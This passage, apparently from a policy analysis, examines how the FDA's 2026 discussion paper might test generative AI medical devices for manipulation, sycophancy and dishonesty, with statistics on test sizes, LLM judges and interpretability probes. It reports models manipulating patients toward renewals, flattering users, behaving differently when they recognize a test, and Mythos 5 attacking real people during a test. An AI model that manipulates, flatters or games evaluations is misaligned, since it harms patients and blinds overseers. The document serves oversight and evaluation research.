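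A list works less well against manipulation that consists of ordinary acts. Suppose a doctor prescribes the device for 12 weeks at a time, and the developer has trained it partly on how many patients renew. In week 11, it starts asking one patient more often about problems she hasn't solved, such as her poor sleep and an argument with her brother. It does this because the renewal date is close, not because her symptoms have changed. Each question is kind and accurate, and a good therapist might ask it. She concludes that she isn't ready to stop and requests another 12 weeks. The device has done nothing on the list, and the draft definition wouldn't cover its behavior either, because no single sentence uses her circumstances as pressure.

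Testers could use a matched test for manipulation. They would present the same patient twice, with the same symptoms and history, once with a week left on the prescription and once with eight weeks left, and compare the device's questions. If the treatment gives no reason for a difference, the difference is evidence of manipulation. This test is more general than a rule against dwelling on unsolved problems near renewal, which would fix only this case and would keep the device from discussing those problems with a patient who was still ill. The test resembles Moti Gorin's view that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, except that testers wouldn't have to show that anything was deliberate.

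A device that pressures every patient equally would show no difference when testers vary a patient's details, so the regulator would still need the list. Testers would also have to guess which details to vary. They can infer from the intended use that symptoms may properly change a conversation and that a renewal date should not, but the model might respond to something else, such as loneliness or the time of night. The best clue is what the developer rewarded during training, such as ratings, session length or renewals, but a manufacturer that uses another company's foundation model may not know this.

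## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on assessing devices by competency

Behavioral tests could soon become part of US device reviews. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper of August 18, 2026, outlines how the agency might assess generative devices much as the medical profession assesses doctors. A device would take standardized tests, then perform in real or realistic practice, and then undergo further checks while on sale.

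The paper is not binding. The FDA states on its website that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't convey what evidence the agency will expect. It leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal authority to carry out these ideas or would need more. The public had until October 19 to comment on the paper's 26 questions.

Formal policy may be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington's client alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance documents years later. But in 2020, before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so, it authorized the first predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer make specified changes without a new submission. Ideas from the 2026 paper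 could likewise reach manufacturers through individual reviews before the FDA issues any guidance.

### Two axes of risk

The FDA would ask for more evidence as the risk rises, and it would judge risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts:

- It gives non-directive information, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
- It directs an action, such as going to the emergency department.
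- It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts entirely on its own.

The other axis is how much harm, from limited to severe, could result from relying on an incorrect output. In the agency's examples, as relayed by Innolitics, advising hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, but advising a patient with chest pain on whether to seek emergency care is high-risk, even though the software only provides information in both cases. The agency also ranks software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat below software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

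The agency would look at the substance of the output, so adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive. Software for patients may count as riskier because patients often can't check what it tells them. The FDA would also consider how a whole conversation might realistically develop, since one that begins with general information can end with instructions.

The depression device would probably rank high on both axes, because it influences what patients do about work, family and treatment, and no clinician sits in on the sessions. But the second axis covers only incorrect outputs. In the invented conversation, the device makes a patient feel guilty about seeing a friend without saying anything incorrect. A manufacturer could therefore rate the consequences of wrong advice accurately and still leave out harm from pressure. Rating the consequences of "incorrect or inappropriate"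 outputs would include that harm.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the risk management standard. Manufacturers can't yet use the axes to work out what to do because, as Covington points out, the FDA hasn't explained how the axes relate to the three device classes or how much evidence each position would require.

### The ten elements of benchmarking

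Benchmarking means testing the configured device on prepared cases, without patients. The FDA would test the finished product rather than the foundation model alone. This fits the template for disposition claims, in which the version includes the prompt and any filters. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), manufacturers would set the scope, scoring rules, graders and acceptance criteria in advance.

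The FDA lists ten elements and would select among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The first three columns below follow Innolitics' summary of the paper. The last column shows the kind of claim each element would support, a classification the FDA doesn't make.

| Group | Element | What testers would examine | Kind of claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Recognition and escalation | Time taken to escalate, over-reassurance, needless escalation | Mixed |
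| Safety | Scope maintenance | Adversarial prompts, drift out of scope, needless refusals | Disposition |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence on contested or outdated information | Mixed |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions | Performance |
| Clinical proficiency | Information gathering | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early | Mixed |
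| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | Performance |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language | Mixed |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, long conversations | Disposition |
| Generalizability | Subgroup performance | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | Performance |
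| Agentic | Agentic competencies | Planning, noticing tool errors, pausing for human approval | Mixed |

The agentic element applies only to devices that plan and carry out tasks in several steps.

Dose calculation supports a performance claim because testers can sample problems with known answers. Scope maintenance supports a disposition claim because the device has to resist tricks that nobody has tried yet. Escalation involves both, since recognizing the signs of a stroke is a skill with a measurable success rate, while continuing to advise a reluctant patient to call an ambulance is a tendency. Classified this way, seven of the ten elements are at least partly about dispositions, so the FDA is already considering such claims under another name.

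### Escalation, scope, calibration and communication

Four of the elements bear most directly on honesty and manipulation.

The escalation element covers one of the three invented conversations well. A test for over-reassurance should catch the device that left a worsening patient thinking she needn't call her doctor, even though it said nothing false. But a total count of errors wouldn't show whether the errors followed the patient's wishes. The element also covers only safety-critical situations, so it might not apply if a patient asked whether the program was working for her and the device left out that her scores hadn't improved in eight weeks.

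Under scope maintenance, Innolitics lists "emotional manipulation" among the things testers would probe. This is much more likely to mean patients manipulating the device than the device manipulating patients, because the other items are adversarial prompting, prompt injection (text that smuggles instructions into the model's input) and drift out of scope over many turns. For example, a user might beg the depression device to recommend a sleeping pill and claim that nobody else will help. Testing this is worthwhile, and it overlaps with testing for sycophancy, since both involve giving in to a patient. But a device can stay within its scope and still respond poorly by flattering a patient, for example by calling his plan to quit his job "brave."

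Assessing calibration adds to what accuracy scores show because the FDA would treat false confidence as a safety failure. That would favor a device that admits ignorance over an equally accurate one that guesses. But a device's confidence rating also has to hold up when the patient replies, and testers who asked for it only once per case would miss the collapse under mild doubt that Manoranjan and colleagues found.

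Communication is the only element that clearly concerns how the device influences patients, because it refers to coercive language. A remark that makes a patient feel guilty about logging off is too mild to be coercion in the philosophers' strict sense. If graders apply that sense, nearly all the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues classified as manipulative would pass. Empathy also earns credit under this element, and a guilt trip can sound empathetic. Graders should therefore score empathy and pressure separately, so that a warm tone can't offset a manipulative message.

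### What the elements leave out

Several parts of honesty and non-manipulation don't appear in Innolitics' summary of the elements:

- agreeing with the patient on matters within the device's scope
- stating under pressure what the device's own neutral answers contradict
- telling patients that it is software, and what it can't do
- prolonging sessions or encouraging patients to renew
- treating lonely or easily influenced patients differently

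The subgroup element does not cover the last of these, because its categories are demographics, speech and literacy. The model that Williams and colleagues trained singled out users by their character. Results broken down by age and accent could look uniform even if a device that did the same mistreated a few patients in every group.

Manufacturers could add tests for all five without waiting for the FDA, because the agency contemplates tests that a company develops for its own device. But they have little reason to look for faults that competitors may ignore. An eleventh element on honesty and undue influence would be simple to add, and reviewers could require it only for devices that converse with patients.

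The FDA names three problems with published tests: the model may have seen the questions in training, scores may bunch near the maximum, and the cases may not represent real patients. The first is especially serious for tests of behavior, since a model that has learned not to flatter in the published examples may still flatter when the wording changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether qualified third parties could maintain the datasets, run parts of the tests or serve as expert graders. A third party could keep its cases secret. Graders would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, and the FDA would expect the same of an LLM judge.

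### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Because a device may behave differently with real users, the FDA would add clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five approaches in order of rigor:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the device processes inputs that real patients provided in the past.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device runs alongside real care, but its outputs stay hidden and don't affect treatment.
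3. In standardized patient interactions, trained actors play patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians grade how the device handled real cases.
5. In a prospective study, patients use the device and researchers follow what happens to them. Some of these studies are randomized.

The FDA doesn't expect every device to need a prospective study, but the two least demanding approaches can show very little about a conversational device. If testers replay a recorded therapy session, the patient's second message answers the human therapist, not the device. Once the device has said something different, the conversation stops making sense, so testers can grade only one reply at a time. A shadow deployment has the same flaw because patients never see the device's replies and can't react to them. Neither approach is likely to reveal the kind of unsafe agreement that built up over several messages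 in Joy and Farhan's experiment.

Actors are better suited to testing dispositions because they can object, plead, or try to say good night, and can repeat the same scene with many versions of a device. But hiring them for 12 weeks of daily conversations would be expensive, and an actor who isn't depressed can't become dependent on the device in the way a patient might. Simulated patients cost less, but the FDA asks how manufacturers should account for differences between synthetic and real data. More generally, according to the submission that Stanford HAI published in 2025, researchers lack methods complex enough to evaluate how mental health chatbots work in the real world.

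The FDA also has to decide what to compare a device with when a question has no single correct answer. It suggests a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice". For flattery, somebody would first have to measure how often human therapists do it. In an invented example, 50 therapists hold the same scripted conversations with actors, and the median therapist praises a plan to withdraw and asks nothing about it in 2% of them. The device's limit could then be 2%.

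According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care a patient would otherwise receive, which may be none. That would make it much easier to justify a device for patients who refuse therapy. But many of these patients can use a general-purpose chatbot for free, so a fair comparison would include one.

### The argument from clinical licensing

The FDA draws its approach from proposals to regulate AI more like doctors. It cites papers by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum*, by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, and by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, whose *JAMA* paper sets out a licensure framework. In a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, by the regulatory specialists' professional society RAPS, the agency says two recent studies found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque"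 for current device rules. These studies recommend a system modeled on medical training, licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. The FDA has taken up much of this method without endorsing the conclusion that generative AI doesn't fit current device rules.

The argument can be set out in five premises:

1. Nobody can test a doctor, or a device that accepts any question, on every case that will come up.
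2. Society lets doctors practice anyway, after exams and supervised work on a sample of cases.
3. This is reasonable because doctors who handle the sample well usually handle other cases well.
4. A language model that handles a sample well will also usually handle other cases well.
5. Later checks will catch most of the failures that the sample missed.

If all five are true, a regulator can reasonably authorize a device after testing it on a sample.

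Few people would dispute the first three. The fourth is the weakest, because a model's conduct can fail to match its knowledge in ways that a person's rarely does. GPT-4 knew the drug names in Chen and colleagues' experiment and still complied with every illogical request about them, whereas a pharmacist probably would not have. Examiners of doctors can leave many things untested because they know from experience how people behave, but nobody has comparable experience with a model released last month.

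The analogy leaves out that a device can take 100,000 test cases in a week, while a doctor sits an exam once. A regulator can therefore compensate for a device's weaker generalization with a much larger and more varied sample. It can also authorize the device for a specific intended use, which is narrower than the general practice a medical license covers.

The fifth premise depends on someone noticing the failures, and patients may not complain about a manipulative device if they find it helpful. Participants in Sabour and colleagues' study found their advisers helpful.

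### What would replace a doctor's character

State medical boards consider character as well as exam results when they license doctors. They commonly ask applicants about criminal convictions, past discipline and malpractice claims, and they can suspend a skilled doctor for dishonesty or for exploiting patients. If the FDA takes the analogy seriously, it has reason to examine honesty and manipulation separately from clinical skill. A regulator would also need substitutes for the doctor's history, liability and conscience, which boards and the public rely on.

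Teachers and colleagues have seen how a new doctor treats people during years of school and supervised work. A new model version has no such history, and its predecessor's good record may not carry over. But a device can log every conversation, while most therapy sessions leave only the therapist's notes. If privacy rules allow someone to read the logs, a regulator could know far more about how a device treats patients after a few months of use than a licensing board knows about a doctor.

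A doctor who harms patients can face lawsuits or lose the right to practice. A model has no livelihood to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the company that designs it. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Liability would give a company good reason to keep its model from missing a suicide warning, since that could lead to a lawsuit. It would do much less to protect a patient who kept renewing a prescription he didn't need, because he might never realize he had been harmed.

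Conscience matters most in situations that rules and exams don't cover. Medical boards can't measure it in doctors either, but they can assume that most people are reluctant to hurt someone who trusts them. A regulator has no basis for a similar assumption about a model. It could partly compensate by requiring tests under unfamiliar pressures and by limiting what the device may do without a person's approval. These measures would limit the consequences of bad behavior in such situations, but nothing on the FDA's list would give a reviewer reason to expect good behavior.

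### Objections to the paper

Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, and that new names may add confusion. Device engineers already verify that a product meets its specifications and validate that it serves its users' needs. She is largely right about the procedure, which helps manufacturers that want to make a disposition claim because they could use their existing quality procedures. The ten elements do add new content, however. A company can verify a chatbot thoroughly without ever testing for over-reassurance if its specifications don't mention it, and the elements would make that omission harder to defend.

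Her other, more serious objection is that the FDA doesn't explain how to write design inputs, the requirements a product must meet, for a device whose outputs vary. Acceptance criteria normally come from these inputs, so a manufacturer told to set a limit on flattery would have no source for the number.

The limit could be based on the harm it is meant to prevent. In the earlier invented example, flattery in 180 of 36,000 conversations harmed six of 1,000 patients. If the FDA would tolerate harm to only one, the device could flatter in at most 30 conversations, or 1 in 1,200. This calculation depends on an assumed link between flattery and harm, which nobody has measured. Until someone does, comparing the device with human therapists is probably a more practical way to set the limit, even though it would mean accepting whatever harm therapists cause now.

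The last objection is that the FDA may be going beyond what device law allows. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The states license doctors, while the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA can regulate software functions only if they meet the legal definition of a device.

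The boundary is already in dispute. A Utah state office is going ahead with a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions, although the state's medical licensing board has called for the pilot's suspension. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), signed by 11 organizations, asks the federation to push state boards to oppose such systems pending further review. *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted to the American Medical Association (AMA), would have the association draft model legislation to prevent the federation from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers".

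The legal objection seems weak for testing before sale. The FDA would be deciding whether a product is safe and effective for its intended use, not licensing it to practice, and the statute doesn't limit the evidence to accuracy figures. Lenz thinks the proposals for design and premarket review fit existing processes, but that those for monitoring after sale may require new authority, including the idea of accepting more uncertainty before sale in exchange for that monitoring.

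### What commenters asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Opinion had already split after the agency's 2024 advisory meeting. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the industry group AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways.

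The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that companies don't rate similar devices differently. The Chamber doesn't want the FDA to turn the axes into a new classification system or presume that software is riskier because patients use it. It also wants the FDA to drop broad claims of "competency" and evaluate specific tasks under defined conditions of use, including where a device performs unreliably.

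The Chamber's request for defined conditions would improve disposition claims, which mean little without them. But its focus on tasks is a problem, because a purely task-based evaluation could leave out some dispositions. Refraining from making a patient feel guilty, for example, is not a task in the way that gathering information or recognizing an emergency is. The FDA could avoid this problem by requiring manufacturers to test how the device behaves while it performs each task. The Chamber's view of patient-facing software is also hard to apply to the depression device, because no professional reviews what the device says before the patient acts on it.

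The AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. It had made more specific requests to Congress in April 2026, according to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026). It asked for rules that would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bar companies from portraying them as licensed clinicians, with the Federal Trade Commission enforcing the rules against deception. It also wanted limits on chatbots diagnosing and treating mental illness, and FDA review when their output amounts to clinical care. The ten elements leave out some parts of honesty, including disclosure.

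### Foundation Model Device Master Files

A device maker that rents a model from a supplier may not know how the supplier trained it or what the supplier's tests found. To address this, the FDA proposes a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, which would extend an existing program for confidential information about components. The supplier would send the file directly to the FDA, and device makers could refer to it in their submissions with the supplier's permission. The file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, so each manufacturer would still have to provide evidence for its own device.

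Innolitics lists the contents the FDA has in mind: the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, benchmark results by subgroup, safeguards, the availability of audit logs, and commitments to announce updates. Most of these describe how the supplier built and maintains the model. A file could also contain several kinds of behavioral evidence that a device maker can't easily produce:

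- what the supplier rewarded in training, such as user ratings or longer sessions
- rates of sycophancy and deception without any device maker's prompt or filter
- how much these rates change under different system prompts
- signs that the model recognizes tests, and whether it then behaves differently
- research on the internal mechanisms behind a behavior

The first item would probably help most, because it would narrow the search for details that trigger manipulation. The rates would show reviewers how much the device's good behavior depends on its prompt and filter, although they wouldn't describe the finished device.

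Because the file is confidential, the FDA's reviewers may learn from it that a model flatters distressed users, while the device maker, who has to design the filter, does not. The supplier should at least have to tell device makers about any behavior that could harm patients, even if it keeps its training methods secret.

The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics expects some suppliers to use disclosure to attract device makers. That may work for suppliers with good results, but a supplier whose model often misleads users has good reason not to file. Reviewers could ask for more behavioral testing from any device maker whose supplier has no file, which would give device makers a reason to prefer suppliers that disclose.

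## What test results can show about a tendency

Behavioral test results describe conversations that testers have seen, whether the results come from a supplier's confidential file or the manufacturer's own laboratory. Patients will have different conversations. Statistics can help predict how the device will behave in those that resemble the tested ones. For the rest, a reviewer needs some other reason to think that the device will behave as it did in testing.

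### No failures in 3,000 conversations

Suppose a manufacturer runs 3,000 test conversations with the depression device, and graders find no manipulative replies. The true rate could still be above zero, since the testers may have been lucky. If the rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

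(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If a model manipulates no one in 3,000 test conversations, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.1% on its rate of manipulation. If patients hold 100,000 conversations a month, a perfect test score is compatible with up to 100 of them being manipulative.

A failure-rate limit of 1 in 200 requires about 600 conversations without a failure, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000. A single failure in n conversations raises the bound to about 4.7 / n, so a manufacturer that expects one should plan for 4,700 conversations to support a limit of 0.1%. The manufacturer has to fix the number in advance, because a company that keeps testing until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by chance. A disposition claim also has to hold under each pressure it lists. Splitting 3,000 conversations evenly among ten pressures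 leaves 300 for each, which gives a bound of 1% per pressure if there are no failures.

Simulated conversations are cheap, so these numbers look easy to reach. The harder requirement is independence.

### Why 3,000 conversations may count as 300

Testers often write a few scenarios and have a program reword each one many times. If the device handles one wording of a scenario well, it will probably handle the others well too, so each extra wording adds little information. Running the same wording again adds even less, because it only measures randomness in the model's choice of words.

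Survey statisticians have a standard adjustment for this. If each scenario produces m conversations, and outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always the same), then

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a test uses 100 scenarios with 30 wordings each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the 3,000 conversations give about as much information as 309 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to about 1%, or 1,000 conversations a month. A manufacturer that has seen no failures can't calculate the correlation from its results, because they don't vary. The cautious choice is to count scenarios instead of conversations, which gives an upper bound of 3%.

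Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards), describes a test of covert influence campaigns with 10 conversations for each of 16 scenarios. If results within each scenario had a correlation of 0.5, those 160 conversations would provide about as much information as 29 independent ones.

The turns of one conversation are even more closely linked, so a manufacturer that counted 3,000 conversations of 40 turns as 120,000 trials would get a meaningless bound of 0.0025%.

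Scores on single messages can therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in conversations. When Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 single messages that might indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm, 99.3% of its replies were harmless. In longer conversations with a simulated user, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60%. If every reply carried an independent 0.7% risk of harm, conversations would have to run to about 73 replies before only 60% were free of harmful ones. Stricter grading and harder scenarios probably explain some of the gap, but Anthropic's reviewers also noticed in other parts of the testing that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The 60% figure is uncertain by 14 percentage points either way, about what a sample of 47 independent conversations would give.

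### Ordinary use and deliberate search

An upper bound applies only to conversations like those in the sample. Testers can learn the average rate in ordinary use by imitating ordinary patients, and how badly the device can behave by searching for failures, as security testers do, but they cannot substitute one result for the other.

Suppose a search finds that the device wrongly reassures patients in 40% of conversations where the patient mentions that a relative has called them dramatic. If one patient in 10,000 mentions this, these cases add only 0.004 percentage points to the overall rate of wrong reassurance, which no ordinary sample would detect. But each of those patients faces a 40% risk, and people whose families dismiss their distress may be among those who most need help.

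Results from a search for failures also depend on how hard the testers tried. If each attempt to provoke a failure has a 1% chance of working, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. A report could give the same device a failure rate of 1% or 63%, so it has to state the number of attempts.

Anthropic's main audit is a search in which two AI investigators each explore conversation scenarios based on about 2,100 starting instructions, for a total of about 4,100 investigations. The scores are averages on a ten-point scale that combine how often a behavior occurs with how severe it is. They are useful for comparing models, but a reviewer couldn't convert a sycophancy score into the number of patients the device will flatter.

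A reviewer of a medical device should ask for both figures and use the average when comparing benefits and risks. When a search finds a failure, the manufacturer should estimate how many patients might trigger it and fix the cause. The manufacturer then needs new test cases, because a device adjusted until it passes the old ones has been partly fitted to them.

### What an imperfect judge does to the count

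Nobody can afford to have clinicians read 100,000 conversations, so manufacturers will want to use LLM judges. Suppose a judge catches 80% of manipulative conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the others (its specificity), and that the true rate is 0.1%:

| | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge flags it | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Judge passes it | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
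| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 flagged conversations, about 7%, are real cases. The judge reports a rate of 1.08%, more than ten times the true one. If the manufacturer knows how accurate the judge is, it can correct the estimate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.1%.

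When the behavior is rare, a small error in the specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. If the manufacturer had estimated the specificity at 99.1% instead of 99%, the formula would have returned 0.23%. At 98.9%, it would have returned a negative number. Clinicians would have to grade about 38,000 harmless conversations to measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point.

Using the judge as a filter reduces the number of conversations clinicians must read from 100,000 to about 4,100. They read all 1,079 flagged conversations and find the 80 real cases, then read a random 3,000 of the conversations that the judge passed. If they find no failures there, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 99 missed cases, so the batch contains at most about 179 failures, or 0.18%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, was similarly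 cautious when it used an automated monitor to look for cheating. It checked the monitor against cases that people had identified by hand and presented its counts as lower bounds.

Overall agreement with clinicians is a misleading way to qualify an LLM judge when failures are rare. Innolitics has proposed to the FDA that engineers and radiologists audit an LLM grader against acceptance rates above 95%. That could work for common errors in radiology reports. But if 0.1% of conversations are manipulative, a judge that never flags anything will agree 99.9% of the time with clinicians who label every conversation correctly. Reviewers should ask for separate sensitivity and specificity figures, measured on a set that contains plenty of real failures.

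Evidence about judges in health conversations is mixed. In HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, the GPT-4.1 grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. But the graders applied written criteria to single responses, which is easier than noticing that a warm conversation has left a patient with the wrong idea. If a judge is also less sensitive for vulnerable patients, as Jiang and colleagues' classifiers were for vulnerable customers, using one correction for all patients will underestimate the harm to the vulnerable ones.

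An LLM judge may also favor models from its own family. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of bad behavior, sometimes telling it that Claude had produced them and sometimes naming another company's model. It was more lenient toward Claude, though only by 0.1 points out of ten. The FDA's paper would require an LLM judge to be independent, which should reduce this risk. Independence may be harder to achieve in the rest of the testing process, because developers also use models to build the tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the systems that evaluated them.

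### When the model recognizes a test

All the calculations so far assume that the device treats testers as it treats patients, but a model that recognizes a test might behave differently. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from tools can reveal the test. In a therapy app, a simulated patient might reveal it by writing tidy paragraphs during a panic attack.

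A model's ability to recognize a test undermines claims about its disposition more than claims about its performance. Recognizing a test scan doesn't help software find the tumor unless it has memorized the answer. But a conversational model can either flatter a patient or question his plan, and a disposition claim is about which it does. If recognizing the test affects which it does, the test doesn't measure how the model will behave with patients.

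Suppose the device never manipulates anyone in conversations it classifies as likely tests, manipulates 2% of patients in other conversations, and classifies 96% of test conversations as likely tests. The measured rate will be 4% of 2%, or 0.08%, which meets a limit of 0.1%. If it never classifies a conversation with a real patient as a likely test, it will manipulate patients in 2,000 of every 100,000 conversations. Running more test conversations would make the 0.08% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 2%.

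The 2% is invented, but the 96% comes from a real test. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The model may have considered the possibility without believing it or acting on it, and the test wasn't about therapy.

Anthropic's researchers read the model's internal activity during audits and scored whether awareness of a test had shaped "a substantive choice". They found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5, as cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post argues that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how large the effect is, or even whether it makes the model behave better or worse.

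It isn't obvious whether a model that suspects a test will behave better or worse. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a fake test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. In other cases it behaved well while internally representing the conversation as a test. One of these was a long simulated emotional support conversation, similar to those the depression device would have with patients. The model's internal activity represented that conversation as a graded evaluation, although neither the prompts nor its replies mentioned graders.

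Experts disagree about how much good test results now show. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests because they were better trained or because they knew they were being evaluated.

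In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating such conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A manufacturer therefore shouldn't be able to dismiss a transcript of its device manipulating a patient on the grounds that the device believed the patient wasn't real.

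The same investigation shows the risk of relying on what a model says about its own behavior. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A device could similarly explain correctly why false reassurance is dangerous and still offer it.

### Training records and published specifications

If test scores alone can't support a claim about untested conversations, evidence about what produced the behavior, such as the training record, might help. If the model was rewarded for longer sessions, testers would have reason to look for replies that keep patients from leaving. This would be less of a concern if the reward was based on doctors' judgments of each reply.

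A published specification helps in a different way, because outside reviewers can compare the model's conduct with a standard that the developer chose before the results came in. Anthropic, for example, trains its models toward Claude's constitution, in which it asks for consistent behavior "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". Anthropic runs its own comparison and reported that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution.

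But training toward a specification doesn't guarantee that a model will meet it. On MASK, the test that separates lying from error, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt told it to assert something false, such as that the moon landing was faked, it often recognized the falsehood but went along because it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic's audit found the same model somewhat more honest than its predecessors, but the audit mainly covered unprompted behavior, so both results can be right. The MASK result matters more to a device maker, because the maker's system prompt might call for an upbeat tone and the model might judge a little false optimism to be harmless.

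Anthropic puts limited weight on evidence about training processes in its own arguments. From that evidence, its *Risk Report* (2026) concludes only that the processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. For a device, training records are more useful for deciding where to test than for establishing that a fault is absent.

### Looking inside the model

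Interpretability research studies the internal activity that produces a model's behavior, where the causal basis of a disposition would lie.

Research on character traits has made some progress. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of two small open models when they were and weren't showing a trait, such as sycophancy, and extracted a direction that corresponded to it. A model's position along that direction could be used to predict how strongly its response would show the trait, before it started writing. The direction could also be used to detect shifts caused by further training. The predictions worked best for obvious differences, such as a system prompt that demanded flattery. They worked less well for subtle ones, and much of the behavior that worries a device reviewer is subtle.

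Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a simple detector on the internal activity of a 70-billion-parameter model. When set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies in their tests. The detector did better than the hypothetical LLM judge, but if 0.1% of replies were deceptive, about nine in ten alarms would still be false. The researchers concluded that the detector wasn't yet a robust defense.

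Anthropic's newer method translates a model's internal activity into English, and an AI investigator then looks for places where the translation differs from what the model wrote. In transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model internally represented a caveat as important but left it out of its answer. Such omissions cause much false reassurance, and someone reading only the transcript might miss them. But because Anthropic chose concerning transcripts, the findings don't show how often the model does this, and the translations can also be wrong.

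Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested and see whether its behavior changes. In its April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured unspoken awareness of tests, then inhibited the internal representations associated with it. The model behaved somewhat worse, which suggests that awareness had been improving the results. The experiment can't rule out forms of awareness that the researchers didn't find and so didn't suppress.

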